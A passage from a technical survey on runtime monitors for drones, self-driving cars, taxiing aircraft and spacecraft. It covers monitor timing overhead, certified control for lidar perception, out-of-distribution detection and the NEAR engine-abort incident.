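Engineers can instrument the watched program by adding code that reports each relevant event to the monitor. The monitor then receives every such event, but sending the reports takes time. If the drone's planner reports 6,000 events in each run and each report takes a microsecond, its running time rises from 9 milliseconds to 15. The reporting alone would make it miss its deadline, even without counting the time the monitor needs to examine the reports. Goodloe adds that regulators may require the developers to certify the instrumented program again.

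Copilot's sampling avoids this overhead, but a monitor that samples every 100 milliseconds has a 40% chance of missing a bad command that lasts 60 milliseconds. Such gaps matter much less for positions, because a drone flying at 15 m/s can move only 1.5 metres between samples. Sampling is therefore reasonable for a geofence but poorly suited to conditions that involve brief commands or mode changes.

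Sampling also depends on the schedule, because a monitor that runs late samples late. Goodloe's group uses scheduling analysis and experiments to check that the monitor samples often enough. Goodloe reports that this has worked very well on real-time operating systems, but he makes no strong claims for other platforms.

Some monitors watch a program's communications rather than the program itself. Amorim, Gazzillo and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors*, place one between a drone and its ground station, where it checks messages in MAVLink, a widely used drone protocol. Their example is a bug in the autopilot software ArduPilot that could make a drone accept fewer waypoints than the station had announced and fly a route that mixed new waypoints with old ones. A monitor that checks only the physics of the flight would miss this, because the drone flies normally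 even though its route is wrong. A monitor on the link can detect the error by counting the waypoints. It requires no change to the autopilot, but it delays every message that passes through it and can't detect faults that don't show up in the messages.

### Reserving time and memory

With priorities, one of the two programs can always delay the other. ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems, avoids this by dividing a computer into partitions. Each partition has memory that the others cannot overwrite, and it runs only in set time windows that repeat in a fixed cycle. Goodloe's group has run Copilot monitors in their own partition, with narrow channels for observing the watched program. If the monitor is still working when its window closes, it has to wait for the next one, so the watched program runs on time.

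On the delivery drone, the engineers could give the monitor a window of 2 milliseconds in every 20. The planner then finishes within 17 milliseconds, whatever the monitor does. The monitor's 6 milliseconds of work take three windows, so a position reading that arrives just after a window has closed can wait up to 60 milliseconds for a result. This adds about 0.8 metres to the stopping distance compared with the first schedule, where the wait was 9 milliseconds. The windows also reserve 10% of the processor for a monitor that uses 6%, and the mission software can't use the rest. The fallback needs its own windows, which take more processor time because it has to compute commands far more often than the monitor checks the fence.

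This trade-off is worthwhile for the geofence. It is harder to justify on a small drone whose processor is already nearly full, where reserving another 10% may require a bigger computer and battery.

### Moving the monitor to other hardware

A monitor on its own chip takes no processor time from the mission. Researchers often use an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture, so they can later change the condition the monitor checks. Hebballi and colleagues list three drawbacks. An FPGA is slower and larger than a fixed circuit that does the same job, and it uses more power. Rewiring it takes time because thousands or hundreds of thousands of small tables have to be rewritten. The connection between an FPGA and a processor can also carry only a limited amount of data, even when both are on the same piece of silicon. Some designs therefore check only the traffic between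 the processor and the other components. This reduces the data at least tenfold, but engineers have to restate their conditions in coarser terms.

Hebballi and colleagues propose a fixed circuit, placed next to the processor, that engineers can reprogram without changing its wiring. A version that takes 16 true-or-false inputs would occupy 0.55 square millimetres and process 1.25 billion observations a second. These figures come from design software and simulation, since nobody has made the chip.

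A single timed operator in this monitor can span at most 256 time steps, or a fifth of a microsecond at full speed. That suits conditions on individual processor instructions. For a condition about a drone's flight, the engineers would have to feed the monitor readings at a tiny fraction of that speed. Positions and speeds also have to be converted into the monitor's true-or-false inputs, such as "closer than the stopping distance". If software on the main processor does this, that processor takes on part of the monitoring load again.

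A simpler choice is to add a second, ordinary computer. In *SENTIL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) put a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer that costs about $55, in the trunk of an autonomous car. It received the car's sensor data and checked 60 conditions on variables such as lane position, following distance and the probability of a collision. It drew less than 4 watts, a negligible load for a car.

### What recent monitors take

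The car drove 87 km in two hours on public roads. New data arrived 85 times a second, so the computer had 11.76 milliseconds for each round of checks. Each round took 9.57 milliseconds on average and 11.09 at most, and none of the 612,000 rounds missed its deadline. Memory use stayed at 12.3 megabytes.

This is good evidence that a cheap computer can keep up with a real car, but it had little time to spare. In the slowest round each condition took about 0.18 milliseconds, so with four more like them the computer would have missed the deadline, unless the developers spread the work over the Pi's other processor cores. By the rule used earlier for failure-free testing, two hours without a missed deadline support only a rate below 1.5 misses an hour. A single late verdict would probably be harmless in this car, where the computer detected 23 violations but could not act on them.

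The longest observed execution time also doesn't establish the worst case. Quansah and Bonnah's algorithm appears to do more work for some sensor values than for others, although they write that the amount of work doesn't depend on the values. To check that a distance has stayed above a limit, the program keeps only the readings that could still become the lowest in the time window. When a new reading is lower than the stored ones, the program discards them. A sudden low reading, such as when a pedestrian steps out in front of the car, can therefore make it discard hundreds at once. This would probably take only microseconds on a Raspberry Pi, but an engineer who needs a guaranteed time limit would still have to use the time for that step instead of the average.

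Quansah and Bonnah also timed their monitor in simulation, running it with the Apollo driving software in a simulated city on a powerful server. At 500 readings a second, the monitor had 2 milliseconds to process each one and took a median of 0.64. But the average time from sensor to verdict, including the network, was 2.1 milliseconds, so a typical verdict arrived after the next reading.

Amorim and colleagues measured their MAVLink monitor on a Mac mini connected to a simulated drone. An earlier version used the language OCaml, which pauses programs at unpredictable moments to reclaim memory. They warn that a pause of a few milliseconds can cause a missed flight-control deadline. The new version is a C program that reserves all its memory in advance. It cut the total delay per message from about 57 microseconds to 13, and 9 of those 13 came from the test set-up.

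| Monitor | Platform | Workload | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quansah and Bonnah | Raspberry Pi 4 in a moving car | 60 conditions, 85 times a second | 9.57 ms on average, 11.09 ms at most |
| Quansah and Bonnah | Server with a simulated car | 500 readings a second | 0.64 ms median, 1.83 ms at the 99th percentile |
| Amorim and colleagues | Mac mini with a simulated drone | Upload of 100 waypoints | 3.88 µs per active step |
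| Hebballi and colleagues | Circuit design, not manufactured | Up to 16 true-or-false inputs | 0.8 ns between observations |

None of these figures comes from a flight computer. Amorim and colleagues point out that their C code can also run on the small processors in drone autopilots, but those processors are far slower than a Mac mini. A monitor built into the autopilot's own firmware also loses the isolation it had on the link.

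### What non-interference would mean

Ideally, engineers would prove that adding a monitor does no harm. Let S be the system without the monitor and S + M the system with it. Until M intervenes, every sequence of commands that S + M sends to the motors, including their timing, should be one that S could have produced alone. This property is called non-interference.

This requirement is strict enough that the 4-millisecond monitor violates it, because the monitor raises the planner's worst-case time from 15 to 19 milliseconds. A weaker version allows such delays if every task still meets its deadline, and the monitor satisfies it. The weaker version is enough if the deadlines are right, meaning that the drone flies safely when steering commands take up to 19 milliseconds to arrive.

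Goodloe would like the tools that generate monitors to supply each monitor with a proof of non-interference. In 2016 his group had no general theory for this and relied on design choices such as sampling and partitions. SOTER has a theorem that covers part of the problem. If each module is safe by itself and no two modules send the same kind of output, then the whole system meets all its safety conditions. But this theorem also assumes that the modules run on schedule. Every module adds a monitor and a fallback to the processor's load, which makes it harder for the others to run on time.

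Non-interference also does not cover what happens after an intervention, when several monitors may require conflicting responses. Shivakumar and colleagues ranked the three monitors on their delivery robots by hand, with collisions first, then the geofence, then the battery, and left a systematic method for future work.

### When the response stops a task that people need

A monitor can also cause harm by stopping too much of the system. Integrity monitors detect attacks by checking that a program jumps only to permitted places in its code. According to Caulfield and colleagues, existing integrity monitors for real-time systems either halt everything after a violation or record it and let the hijacked program continue.

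They give the example of a syringe pump with a wireless connection. If an attacker hijacks the network task, halting everything also stops the motor that delivers the drug and the sensors that monitor the patient. Their design, PAIR, adds hardware that keeps a list of the tasks allowed to run. When a task violates the rules, the hardware interrupts the processor, removes the task from the list and lets the others continue. The task can return only after a trusted software update. Because the checking happens in hardware, it does not slow the running tasks.

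On an FPGA prototype of a small processor, killing a task and moving on to the next took about 0.136 milliseconds. Even with this delay, the remaining tasks can finish sooner. Suppose the hijacked task takes 0.5 milliseconds and would have run three times while the motor task was waiting. If PAIR stops it after the second run, the motor task avoids a 0.5 millisecond wait and finishes 0.364 milliseconds earlier overall. If PAIR stops it at the end of the third run, the motor task finishes 0.136 milliseconds late, a delay no patient would notice.

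PAIR works well when the pump can do without the hijacked task. If the attacker hijacks the motor task, the pump stops, and a false alarm in that task would also stop it until somebody updates the software. On a drone, killing the task that keeps it upright causes a crash.

*Chameleon* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) therefore replaces the hijacked part. Salehi and Pattabiraman train a separate neural network in advance to imitate each section of the autopilot's code. After an attack, the network for the affected section takes over. It is unlikely to have the same vulnerability because it consists only of arithmetic on a fixed set of numbers. In five missions under attack, the vehicles ended an average of 7.8 metres from their destinations, compared with 48.2 metres for an earlier method that substitutes default values. Salehi and Pattabiraman count anything over 10 metres as a failure.

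Here the fallback is a neural network that nobody has verified, so safety after an attack depends on how well the fallback imitates the original. Even without an attack, the method slowed the software on real vehicles by 8.5% on average and made the firmware about 9% larger. In the drone's schedule with the 4-millisecond monitor, the planner finishes after 19 of its 20 milliseconds, so it would miss its deadline if every task took 8.5% longer.

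## Monitoring a neural network's perception

The monitors described so far get most of their measurements ready-made. A geofence monitor reads the drone's position from a satellite receiver, and Auto GCAS looks up the height of the ground in a stored map. But no map shows where pedestrians are at a given moment. A monitor that checks whether the road ahead is clear has to recognise obstacles in camera images or laser reflections. Self-driving cars use neural networks for this, and those networks are the part of the car that engineers can't verify.

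The arithmetic is no harder than for the drone. A car can stop in time if d ≥ vτ + v²/2a, and a few lines of code can check this. But d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, and in the usual Simplex design it comes from the same perception software that the main controller uses, so the network is back in the trusted base. If that software misses a pedestrian 20 metres ahead and reports a parked van at 80 metres as the nearest obstacle, the check passes and the fallback does not brake.

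*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) points out that a neural network is hard to verify both because it is large and because nobody has a precise statement of what it should output for each image. Developers use machine learning because they can't write one. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) goes further and suggests that some vision algorithms may be inherently impossible to verify against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety.

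The problem remains open. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still describe severe difficulties with scale and specifications. They recommend monitors and explicit interfaces around the networks, through which a perception component would report its uncertainty and flag anything it doesn't recognise. They also accept that perception errors will get into any scene description the monitor receives.

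### Verifiable, tolerant and sensitive

Jackson and colleagues, who worked mainly at MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, considered giving the monitor a simpler perception system of its own but abandoned the idea. They want a monitor to be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive, and they argue that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car can't be all three. A verifiable monitor is small and simple enough for formal proof or exhaustive testing. A tolerant one intervenes only when the proposed action would be unsafe, and a sensitive one keeps the vehicle safe across a wide range of typical conditions.

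A monitor can easily have any two of the three properties of being verifiable, sensitive and tolerant. One that never lets the car move is verifiable and sensitive, and one that never intervenes is verifiable and tolerant. A monitor that reads the output of the car's full perception system can be sensitive and tolerant, but it is hard to verify because its correctness depends on neural networks. Jackson and colleagues put Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe driving distances, in this last group.

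Automatic emergency braking, which many ordinary cars have, uses radar to detect when the car in front is dangerously close. Jackson and colleagues require a sensitive monitor to prevent a collision whenever it could have done so, and automatic emergency braking doesn't meet this requirement because it may brake too late. A car travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary one needs 25 metres to stop if it can brake at 8 m/s². If the system waits until the gap is 15 metres, the car still hits the other at almost 13 m/s, which makes the crash much less severe but doesn't prevent it. Braking earlier would prevent more collisions, but it would probably also mean braking for cars that the driver was about to steer around.

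Snow can make it impossible for a simple monitor to avoid both false alarms and missed obstacles. Suppose a monitor uses lidar, a scanner that measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses, and brakes when the share of reflections from within the stopping distance exceeds a threshold. In a snowfall, nearby flakes might cause 15% of the reflections on an empty road. On a clear day, a motorcycle ahead might cause 8%. With a threshold above 15%, the car brakes for neither the snow nor the motorcycle. With a threshold below 8%, it brakes for both. With a threshold in between, it brakes for the snow but not for the motorcycle.

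A filter that recognises snowflakes could tell them apart from real obstacles, but engineers would then have to verify the filter. A cruder filter would keep the code simple, but it may remove real obstacles along with the snow.

This argument rests on experience with current sensors rather than proof. Tolerance and sensitivity are matters of degree, and the amount of perception a monitor needs depends on where the vehicle drives. A slow shuttle on a fenced track could stop for anything its laser detects, and an occasional stop for a bird would be acceptable. On a motorway, unnecessary emergency braking is dangerous. Jackson and colleagues add that handing control to a human driver is not a safe alternative, because drivers who only supervise stop paying attention. Their claim seems right for ordinary roads.

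### How certified control works

Jackson and colleagues' solution exploits the difference between finding an answer and checking one. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anybody can check a completed grid in a minute. In certified control, the main controller has to find evidence that its next action is safe, and the monitor only has to check that evidence. It works as follows:

1. The lidar measures the distance to points in the scene and attaches a cryptographic signature to each measurement.
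2. The main controller interprets the measurements with whatever software its developers like, including neural networks, and chooses an action, such as driving on at the current speed.
3. The controller selects signed measurements that support this action and sends them to the monitor together with the action. Jackson and colleagues call this package a certificate.
4. The monitor checks the signatures and the evidence. If both are in order, it lets the action through. Otherwise it blocks the action or substitutes a safer one.

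Because the measurements are signed, the controller can leave some out but can't invent or alter them. A pulse that returns from a wall 60 metres away has travelled through 60 metres of empty air, so enough of these pulses spread across the lane prove that nothing large is in the way.

To check this, the monitor works out where each pulse crossed an imaginary screen at the stopping distance D. A point at forward distance f and sideways position r crosses the screen at r × D/f. With a stopping distance of 30 metres, for example, a point 60 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right crosses it 1.5 metres to the right. The certificate arranges the points in horizontal rows, and the monitor checks three properties:

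- **Distance.** Every point is at least D away.
- **Spread.** The rows reach from one side of the lane to the other, and from the bottom of the area the car needs to the top.
- **Density.** Neighbouring points in a row, and neighbouring rows, are no further apart than a set maximum, and every point lies close to the height of its row.

An object that is larger than the allowed gaps and inside the stopping distance must block at least one pulse. If the controller includes the blocked pulse, the distance check fails. If it leaves the pulse out, the gap becomes too wide and the density check fails.

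The same density check lets the controller ignore snow. Suppose the maximum allowed gap within a row is 20 centimetres. Removing a snowflake might widen a gap from 8 to 16 centimetres, and the certificate would still pass, but removing a branch 40 centimetres wide would leave a gap of at least 40 centimetres, and the certificate would fail. The monitor doesn't need a description of snow, and it works the same way whatever method the controller uses to identify snow points.

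### What the tests and the proof covered

Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car with a lidar scanner and a camera. The controller labelled a point as snow if it had unusually few neighbours. When they dropped confetti in front of the car and left enough room ahead, the monitor accepted the certificates. They then made the controller wrongly filter out thin plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The monitor rejected the certificates because the cables left gaps in the rows.

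The confetti test is evidence of tolerance and the cable test is evidence of sensitivity, although the paper labels them the other way round. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran, so the tests show that the method can work but not how often it fails. The car also never measured its speed accurately enough for the monitor to use, so the monitor always assumed the stopping distance at maximum speed.

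The monitor has 32 lines of code, against 2,162 for the part of the controller that produces the certificate. This ratio somewhat overstates the reduction in code to verify, because about 95% of the controller's lines belong to two general-purpose libraries, and the team's own code for generating certificates has only 98 lines. But a real car would use neural networks and far more elaborate filters, and the monitor would not need more code to handle them. The trusted base still includes the lidar, the brakes, the low-level controller and whatever isolates the monitor from the rest of the software.

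Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the 32 lines implement the monitor's specification. They wrote down what must be true at each point of the program and showed that each step preserves it. They also argued that a certificate meeting the specification rules out obstacles above a certain size. Part of that argument is a lemma about points on a line, which they checked with a solver for up to about 100 points.

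But the paper's specification does not require a certificate's list of row heights to be the same length as its separate list of the points in each row. A faulty controller could therefore send two row heights, one at the top of the lane and one at the bottom, and no laser points. Every check on the points would pass because there would be none to check, and the monitor as printed would approve driving on. Signatures would not help, since the certificate would contain nothing to sign. Comparing the lengths of the two lists would fix this.

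The paper's limit on the height of undetected obstacles also appears to be too low. If rows are at most 20 centimetres apart and points may lie 5 centimetres above or below their row, the paper's formula gives a limit of 25 centimetres. But all the points in the upper row could be 5 centimetres too high while all those in the lower row are 5 centimetres too low, which leaves a gap of 30 centimetres.

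Both mistakes are easy to correct and leave the idea intact. They show how hard it is to be sure that a monitor is free of faults, even when it is only 32 lines long and comes with a proof. The proof establishes that the code matches the specification, but the specification allows the empty certificate. A solver that checked the whole argument, from the specification to the absence of obstacles, would probably have caught both mistakes.

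The team timed the signatures but left them out of the lidar experiment, so the test results don't include the time they add. The fastest scheme took 1.4 milliseconds to sign and check 100 points, while RSA, a common public-key method, took about 506 milliseconds. The scanner has to sign every point because the controller might select any of them. Signing alone took 0.6 milliseconds per 100 points, or about 170,000 points a second. Many scanners produce more points than that, so they would need faster hardware.

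### What the monitor still can't guarantee

Certified control does not fully resolve the conflict between the three properties. The small monitor can be both verifiable and sensitive to obstacles above a given size, but its tolerance depends on the controller. If a bug keeps the controller from assembling a good certificate, the monitor stops the car on an empty road. Unlike a conventional monitor, which intervenes falsely only when it misjudges the situation, this one can work correctly and still intervene needlessly, at a rate that depends on unverified software.

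Jackson and colleagues think it is reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but they concede that this becomes a problem when the intervention is itself risky. Stopping on a motorway would often be risky. The developers would have to measure how often the controller fails to produce a certificate, and every new version of the neural network could change that rate.

The lidar certificate also deals only with size and shape. A paper bag and a falling rock can leave the same hole in the points, so the monitor treats them alike. A tall, thin pole could fit between the points of every row without breaking a rule. Gaps between rows grow with distance because the scanner sends out pulses at fixed angles. If the rows are 2 degrees apart, the gap at 30 metres is about a metre, enough for a small child to stand in. Tightening the density rule wouldn't help, because the scanner couldn't supply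 the extra rows and the monitor would reject every certificate.

Jackson and colleagues stress that such limits weaken the property the monitor guarantees but don't make the guarantee less credible. This is an advantage because engineers at least know which obstacles the monitor covers, though a passenger would probably care more about the obstacles it doesn't cover.

The approach also assumes that the controller has checkable evidence. Some developers train a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. Such a network may drive well, but it doesn't produce measurements that a simple program can use to confirm that the road is clear.

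### Checking lane markings

The certificate works only if the monitor has the lane's position, and finding that position is a separate perception problem. Jackson and colleagues therefore designed a second certificate, which contains a signed camera image and the lane-line positions the controller reports. The monitor first checks that the lines are roughly parallel and the right distance apart (12 feet on a US freeway). It then uses conventional image processing to check that the image has bright edges where the lines should be.

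Jackson and colleagues tested the monitor on recordings from openpilot, a driver-assistance system that detects lanes with a neural network. The monitor caught several errors, all of which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. But it also rejected correct lane lines when the paint was faded, and it could not confirm the lines when queuing cars covered them. Each check took 0.18 seconds on a laptop, during which a car at 30 m/s travels more than 5 metres. Jackson and colleagues have not proved this monitor correct. It is also much closer in size to the experimental controller that it checked, with 325 lines of code to the controller's 1,072.

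Jackson and colleagues consider this lane-line certificate inherently less trustworthy than the lidar one, because a white line marks a lane only by convention, whereas a laser reflection is physical evidence of empty space. Bands of sunlight along a concrete barrier can look just like paint, and they believe that this has caused Tesla cars to steer towards barriers. To address this problem, they required laser points that show the lines are on the ground. In a test with one line of tape on a raised platform, the monitor correctly rejected the certificate. But this check depends on the location of the ground, which the monitor accepted from the controller without evidence. The software that finds the ground was therefore in the trusted base, and they considered it too complex to verify easily.

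### An aircraft that taxis by camera

A monitor can avoid most of this difficulty if another instrument measures the same quantities that the network estimates. Boeing developed an experimental system that uses a neural network to steer an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. The network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's cross-track error (its sideways distance from the centreline) and its heading error (the angle between its heading and the centreline).

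In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a flight simulator to search for situations in which the network failed. They found several distinct kinds of failure and eliminated some by retraining the network.

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, led a team that built a runtime-assurance system around the network. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work under its Assured Autonomy programme. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four monitors, three of which estimate the cross-track error without the network:

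| Monitor | Method | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Adds up velocity readings from GPS | Preferred |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection | If GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up acceleration readings | If neither of the others is available |
| Confidence | Judges whether the network's input resembles its training data | To decide whether the network may resume after an intervention |

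The order makes sense because errors accumulate at different rates. After a minute, a constant error of 0.1 m/s in the sideways velocity puts the satellite estimate off by 6 metres, while a constant error of only 0.01 m/s² in the acceleration puts the inertial estimate off by 18 metres, because the resulting position error grows with the square of the time. The vision monitor doesn't drift, so the system uses it to correct the satellite monitor's position estimate.

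This correction makes the monitors less independent than they look. If the vision monitor mistakes another painted line for the centreline, it passes the error to the satellite monitor, which can then pass it to the inertial one. The vision monitor also uses a camera, as the network does, so glare could cause errors in both at once. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend such diversity among monitors but, like Littlewood and Rushby, warn against assuming that failures are independent.

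The fallback has two levels. If the aircraft is somewhat off the centreline, or if the system predicts that it would be too far off by the time it stopped, the aircraft slows down or halts. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so it avoids some needless stops on the runway.

Halving the aircraft's speed makes it stop closer to the centreline. Let e be the cross-track error, ψ the heading error and s the stopping distance. If the aircraft rolls straight on while it brakes, it stops e + s·sin ψ from the centreline. With e at 3 metres, ψ at 5 degrees and s at 40 metres, that is about 6.5 metres. At half the speed, the stopping distance falls to 10 metres and the aircraft stops about 3.9 metres from the centreline.

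### What Collins verified and tested

The team generated two components from formal specifications, with proofs that they are correct. One selects the monitor with the most confident estimate, and the other selects normal speed, slowing down or halting. According to Cofer, the team also wrote the safety argument in a form that a program can check, and analyzed a model of the whole architecture with AGREE, a tool that shows whether the system is safe if every component meets its guarantees.

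Cofer describes the algorithms in the monitors only as traditional ones that engineers have verified or could verify. The proofs therefore show that the system picks the most confident estimate and responds to it correctly, but not that the estimate is right. They would not protect against a vision monitor that is confident but wrong. Cofer himself asks whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

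To test the system, the team deliberately trained networks badly. One was trained only on morning images and then had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. Both times, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Boeing also ran tests with a small real aircraft, combining Collins's work with that of other teams. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports that the aircraft detected an obstacle and went around it, and that when something obscured the camera, it stopped until it could safely continue.

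These demonstrations cover a few chosen failures. They tell us little about how reliable the system is, because neither Cofer nor DARPA reports how often the monitors missed a deviation or stopped the aircraft needlessly. Errors in a network trained without afternoon data are also unusually easy to provoke and detect.

*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, shows how much a monitor's interventions depend on how far the aircraft is allowed to stray from the centreline. Working for NASA and Boeing, they simulated the same kind of taxiing system from many starting positions and counted a run as a failure if the aircraft ever exceeded the limit. Almost every run failed with a limit of 30 feet, and about half failed with a limit of 40 feet. With a large enough limit all runs succeeded, but the aircraft might then leave the runway before a monitor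 using that limit reacted.

Some of their checks only test whether the network's outputs are within a range. Like a range check on the thermostat's probe, these checks can't detect a wrong value within that range, such as a report of 1 metre when the aircraft is 12 metres off.

He and colleagues also give a formula meant to raise an alarm when a heading error above 10 degrees lasts more than 10 seconds. As printed, it requires the error to stay above 10 degrees until it falls to 8 or less, so an error of 9 degrees sets off the alarm immediately. An aircraft turning smoothly back towards the centreline would cause a false alarm as its error fell from 10 degrees to 8.

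The taxiing monitors avoid the conflict between the three properties because their condition is about a known runway. "Stay near the centreline" is really a geofence, and satellite and inertial sensors can check it without recognising anything, though they can't detect a baggage cart. In a later Collins project on avoiding other aircraft, the intruder broadcasts its own position by radio, so the monitor again needs no vision. Cofer (2023) describes that project in the talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, where he calls perception a strength of neural networks but also the hardest part to verify. He expects complex vision networks to remain a problem wherever regulators demand the highest assurance levels.

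### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

When no other instrument can check a network's output, developers can monitor whether the input is one the network can be expected to handle. An out-of-distribution detector estimates whether an input differs from the network's training data, as a snowy street might for a network trained in California. It may use the input itself, the network's internal activity or the confidence of the output. The detector can flag an input in which the network might miss a pedestrian without having to find the pedestrian itself.

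*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* tests such a detector on the software that predicts where other road users will go, a step after perception. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) starts from CUSUM, a classical method for detecting that a stream of data has changed. CUSUM keeps a running score S and updates it with each observation x:

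S ← max(0, S + log(g(x)/f(x))).

Here f(x) is the probability of the observation under familiar conditions, and g(x) is its probability after the change. Each observation that is twice as likely under g as under f adds 0.69 to the score. With an alarm threshold of 6.9, ten of these in a row raise the alarm.

In practice nobody knows g, because it describes conditions that the developers did not anticipate. The detector took an average of 8.2 steps to detect a change when it was given g exactly, and 12.4 when it was not. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, a car at 15 m/s travels almost 19 metres in 12.4 steps, which is a long way in a city street. The false-alarm rate stayed stable even when the assumed spread of the data was wrong by 50%. This is useful, but it depends on an accurate model of familiar conditions. That dependence and the detection delay are reasons to doubt the paper's conclusion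 that the detector is ready for deployment.

The paper also measures accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random unfamiliar case a higher score than a random familiar one. This fell from 0.95 with full knowledge of g to 0.895 without it. Those numbers sound high, but they can hide large error rates. Suppose a detector judges each image separately, and its scores for familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width:

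| AUROC | False alarms on familiar images | Unfamiliar images missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 0.895 | 1 in 100 | 71% |
| 0.95 | 1 in 10,000 | 92% |

At ten images a second, a monitor that raises one false alarm per 100 images raises one every ten seconds. At one per 10,000 images, it raises one about every 17 minutes, which is still too often for a car that brakes in response. These figures are illustrative and aren't the paper's results, since its detector gathers evidence over several steps. They show why an engineer can't tell from an AUROC alone whether a monitor is tolerant or sensitive.

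### Why the verification problem returns

An out-of-distribution detector usually learns from data too, and "unfamiliar" is no easier to specify than "pedestrian". Developers must therefore rely on measured error rates, and they cannot use the Littlewood and Rushby bound to claim credit for a monitor that sometimes misses. By the rule used earlier for failure-free testing, they would need to test the detector on about 300 unfamiliar inputs without a miss to support a miss rate below 1%. Those inputs would also have to be representative of the surprises the car will meet on the road, and developers cannot collect such a sample because those surprises include situations nobody has thought of.

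Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would check whether an input is unfamiliar, when the monitor needs to check whether the system is safe. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that a system can operate safely in an unknown situation, and that high accuracy does not amount to safety. A network may correctly handle a purple bus even if it has never seen one, and stopping just because the bus is unfamiliar would be a false intervention. The network can also miss an ordinary pedestrian on an ordinary street, where there is nothing unfamiliar to detect.

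Another approach is to have the network estimate its own uncertainty. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), a network locates features in the camera image from which a computer can work out the aircraft's position, and it gives an expected error for each one. A monitor then checks whether the features are consistent with each other. GPS receivers do a similar check when they have signals from more satellites than they need. They test whether all the signals fit one position, and a large mismatch means that at least one signal is wrong.

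The check is ordinary arithmetic, so engineers could plausibly verify it. In a typical version, the monitor divides each disagreement by the predicted error, squares the result and adds up the squares. If a feature is 6 pixels from where the others imply it should be, and the network predicts an error of 2 pixels, that feature contributes 9 to the total. If the network predicts an error of 6 pixels, it contributes only 1. The monitor therefore depends on an estimate from the network it is supposed to check. It also can't detect a mistake that affects all the features in the same way. If the network has located a parallel runway of the same size, the features will still agree with each other.

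Such errors matter less in Collins's system, where the confidence monitor only helps decide when the network may resume steering after the aircraft has slowed or stopped. If the monitor wrongly classifies an image as unfamiliar, the aircraft waits longer than necessary. The opposite error lets the network steer again, but the other monitors still compare the aircraft's position with the runway. A car that resumes after the same error has no second check for people in the road.

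## False interventions on the NEAR spacecraft and Qantas Flight 72

Operators rarely publish how often their monitors intervene needlessly, and the Air Force's counts for Auto GCAS exclude such interventions. But official investigators have reconstructed two of them on other vehicles in detail. In December 1998, software on NASA's NEAR spacecraft shut down a healthy engine. In October 2008, the flight computers on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, pushed the plane's nose down in response to a danger that did not exist.

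### A limit that a normal engine start exceeded

The Near Earth Asteroid Rendezvous (NEAR) spacecraft was on its way to orbit the asteroid Eros. On 20 December 1998, it started its main engine for a planned 15-minute burn, the first and largest of four needed to match the asteroid's speed. The engine stopped within a fraction of a second.

*The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (Hoffman, Ebert and colleagues, 1999), the final report of the official review board, traces the shutdown to a limit on sideways acceleration that was meant to detect an engine pushing in the wrong direction. Accelerometers took 100 readings a second, and the software averaged them in groups of four and aborted the burn if an average exceeded 0.10 m/s². When the engine lit, the jolt flexed the structure that connected it to the rest of the spacecraft, and the accelerometers probably registered more than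 0.15 m/s². The engine and accelerometers were working properly and the software made the comparison correctly, but the limit was too low.

The engineers had data that could have warned them. During the main engine's only previous burn, in July 1997, the accelerometers had recorded a similar jolt. That burn succeeded, and nobody recognized what the jolt meant for the next one, when the spacecraft would carry less propellant and might shake more.

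Hoffman and colleagues think that during the start-up the software should have ignored the accelerometers, or at least used heavier filtering or a higher limit. Ignoring them for one second would have added little risk, because a real sideways push of 0.15 m/s² adds only 0.15 m/s in that time, and the burn was meant to add 650 m/s. A much longer wait would be riskier, because an engine pushing off-centre also makes the spacecraft spin.

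### The missing command

After an abort, NEAR was supposed to turn its solar panels to the Sun, point an antenna towards Earth and wait for instructions. It normally turned using reaction wheels, which spin to rotate a spacecraft without burning fuel. During an engine burn it steered with thrusters instead, so the abort script needed a command to switch back to the wheels, but that command was missing.

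The thrusters therefore began turning the spacecraft at about 1 degree per second. The script cut power to the thrusters 24 seconds after the abort, leaving the wheels to stop the rotation. It was too fast for them, and NEAR rotated past the direction of the Sun. Controllers lost contact 37 seconds after the abort.

The software now planned a momentum dump, in which thrusters remove excess rotation. The thrusters first had to warm up for 30 minutes, and another badly chosen limit prolonged the wait. The wheels were spinning faster than this limit, so the software discarded their speeds as invalid, calculated that the momentum was low, and cancelled the dump. When the readings came back into range, it restarted the warm-up timer. Like the monitor on American Airlines Flight 903, this check rejected true readings because they were extreme.

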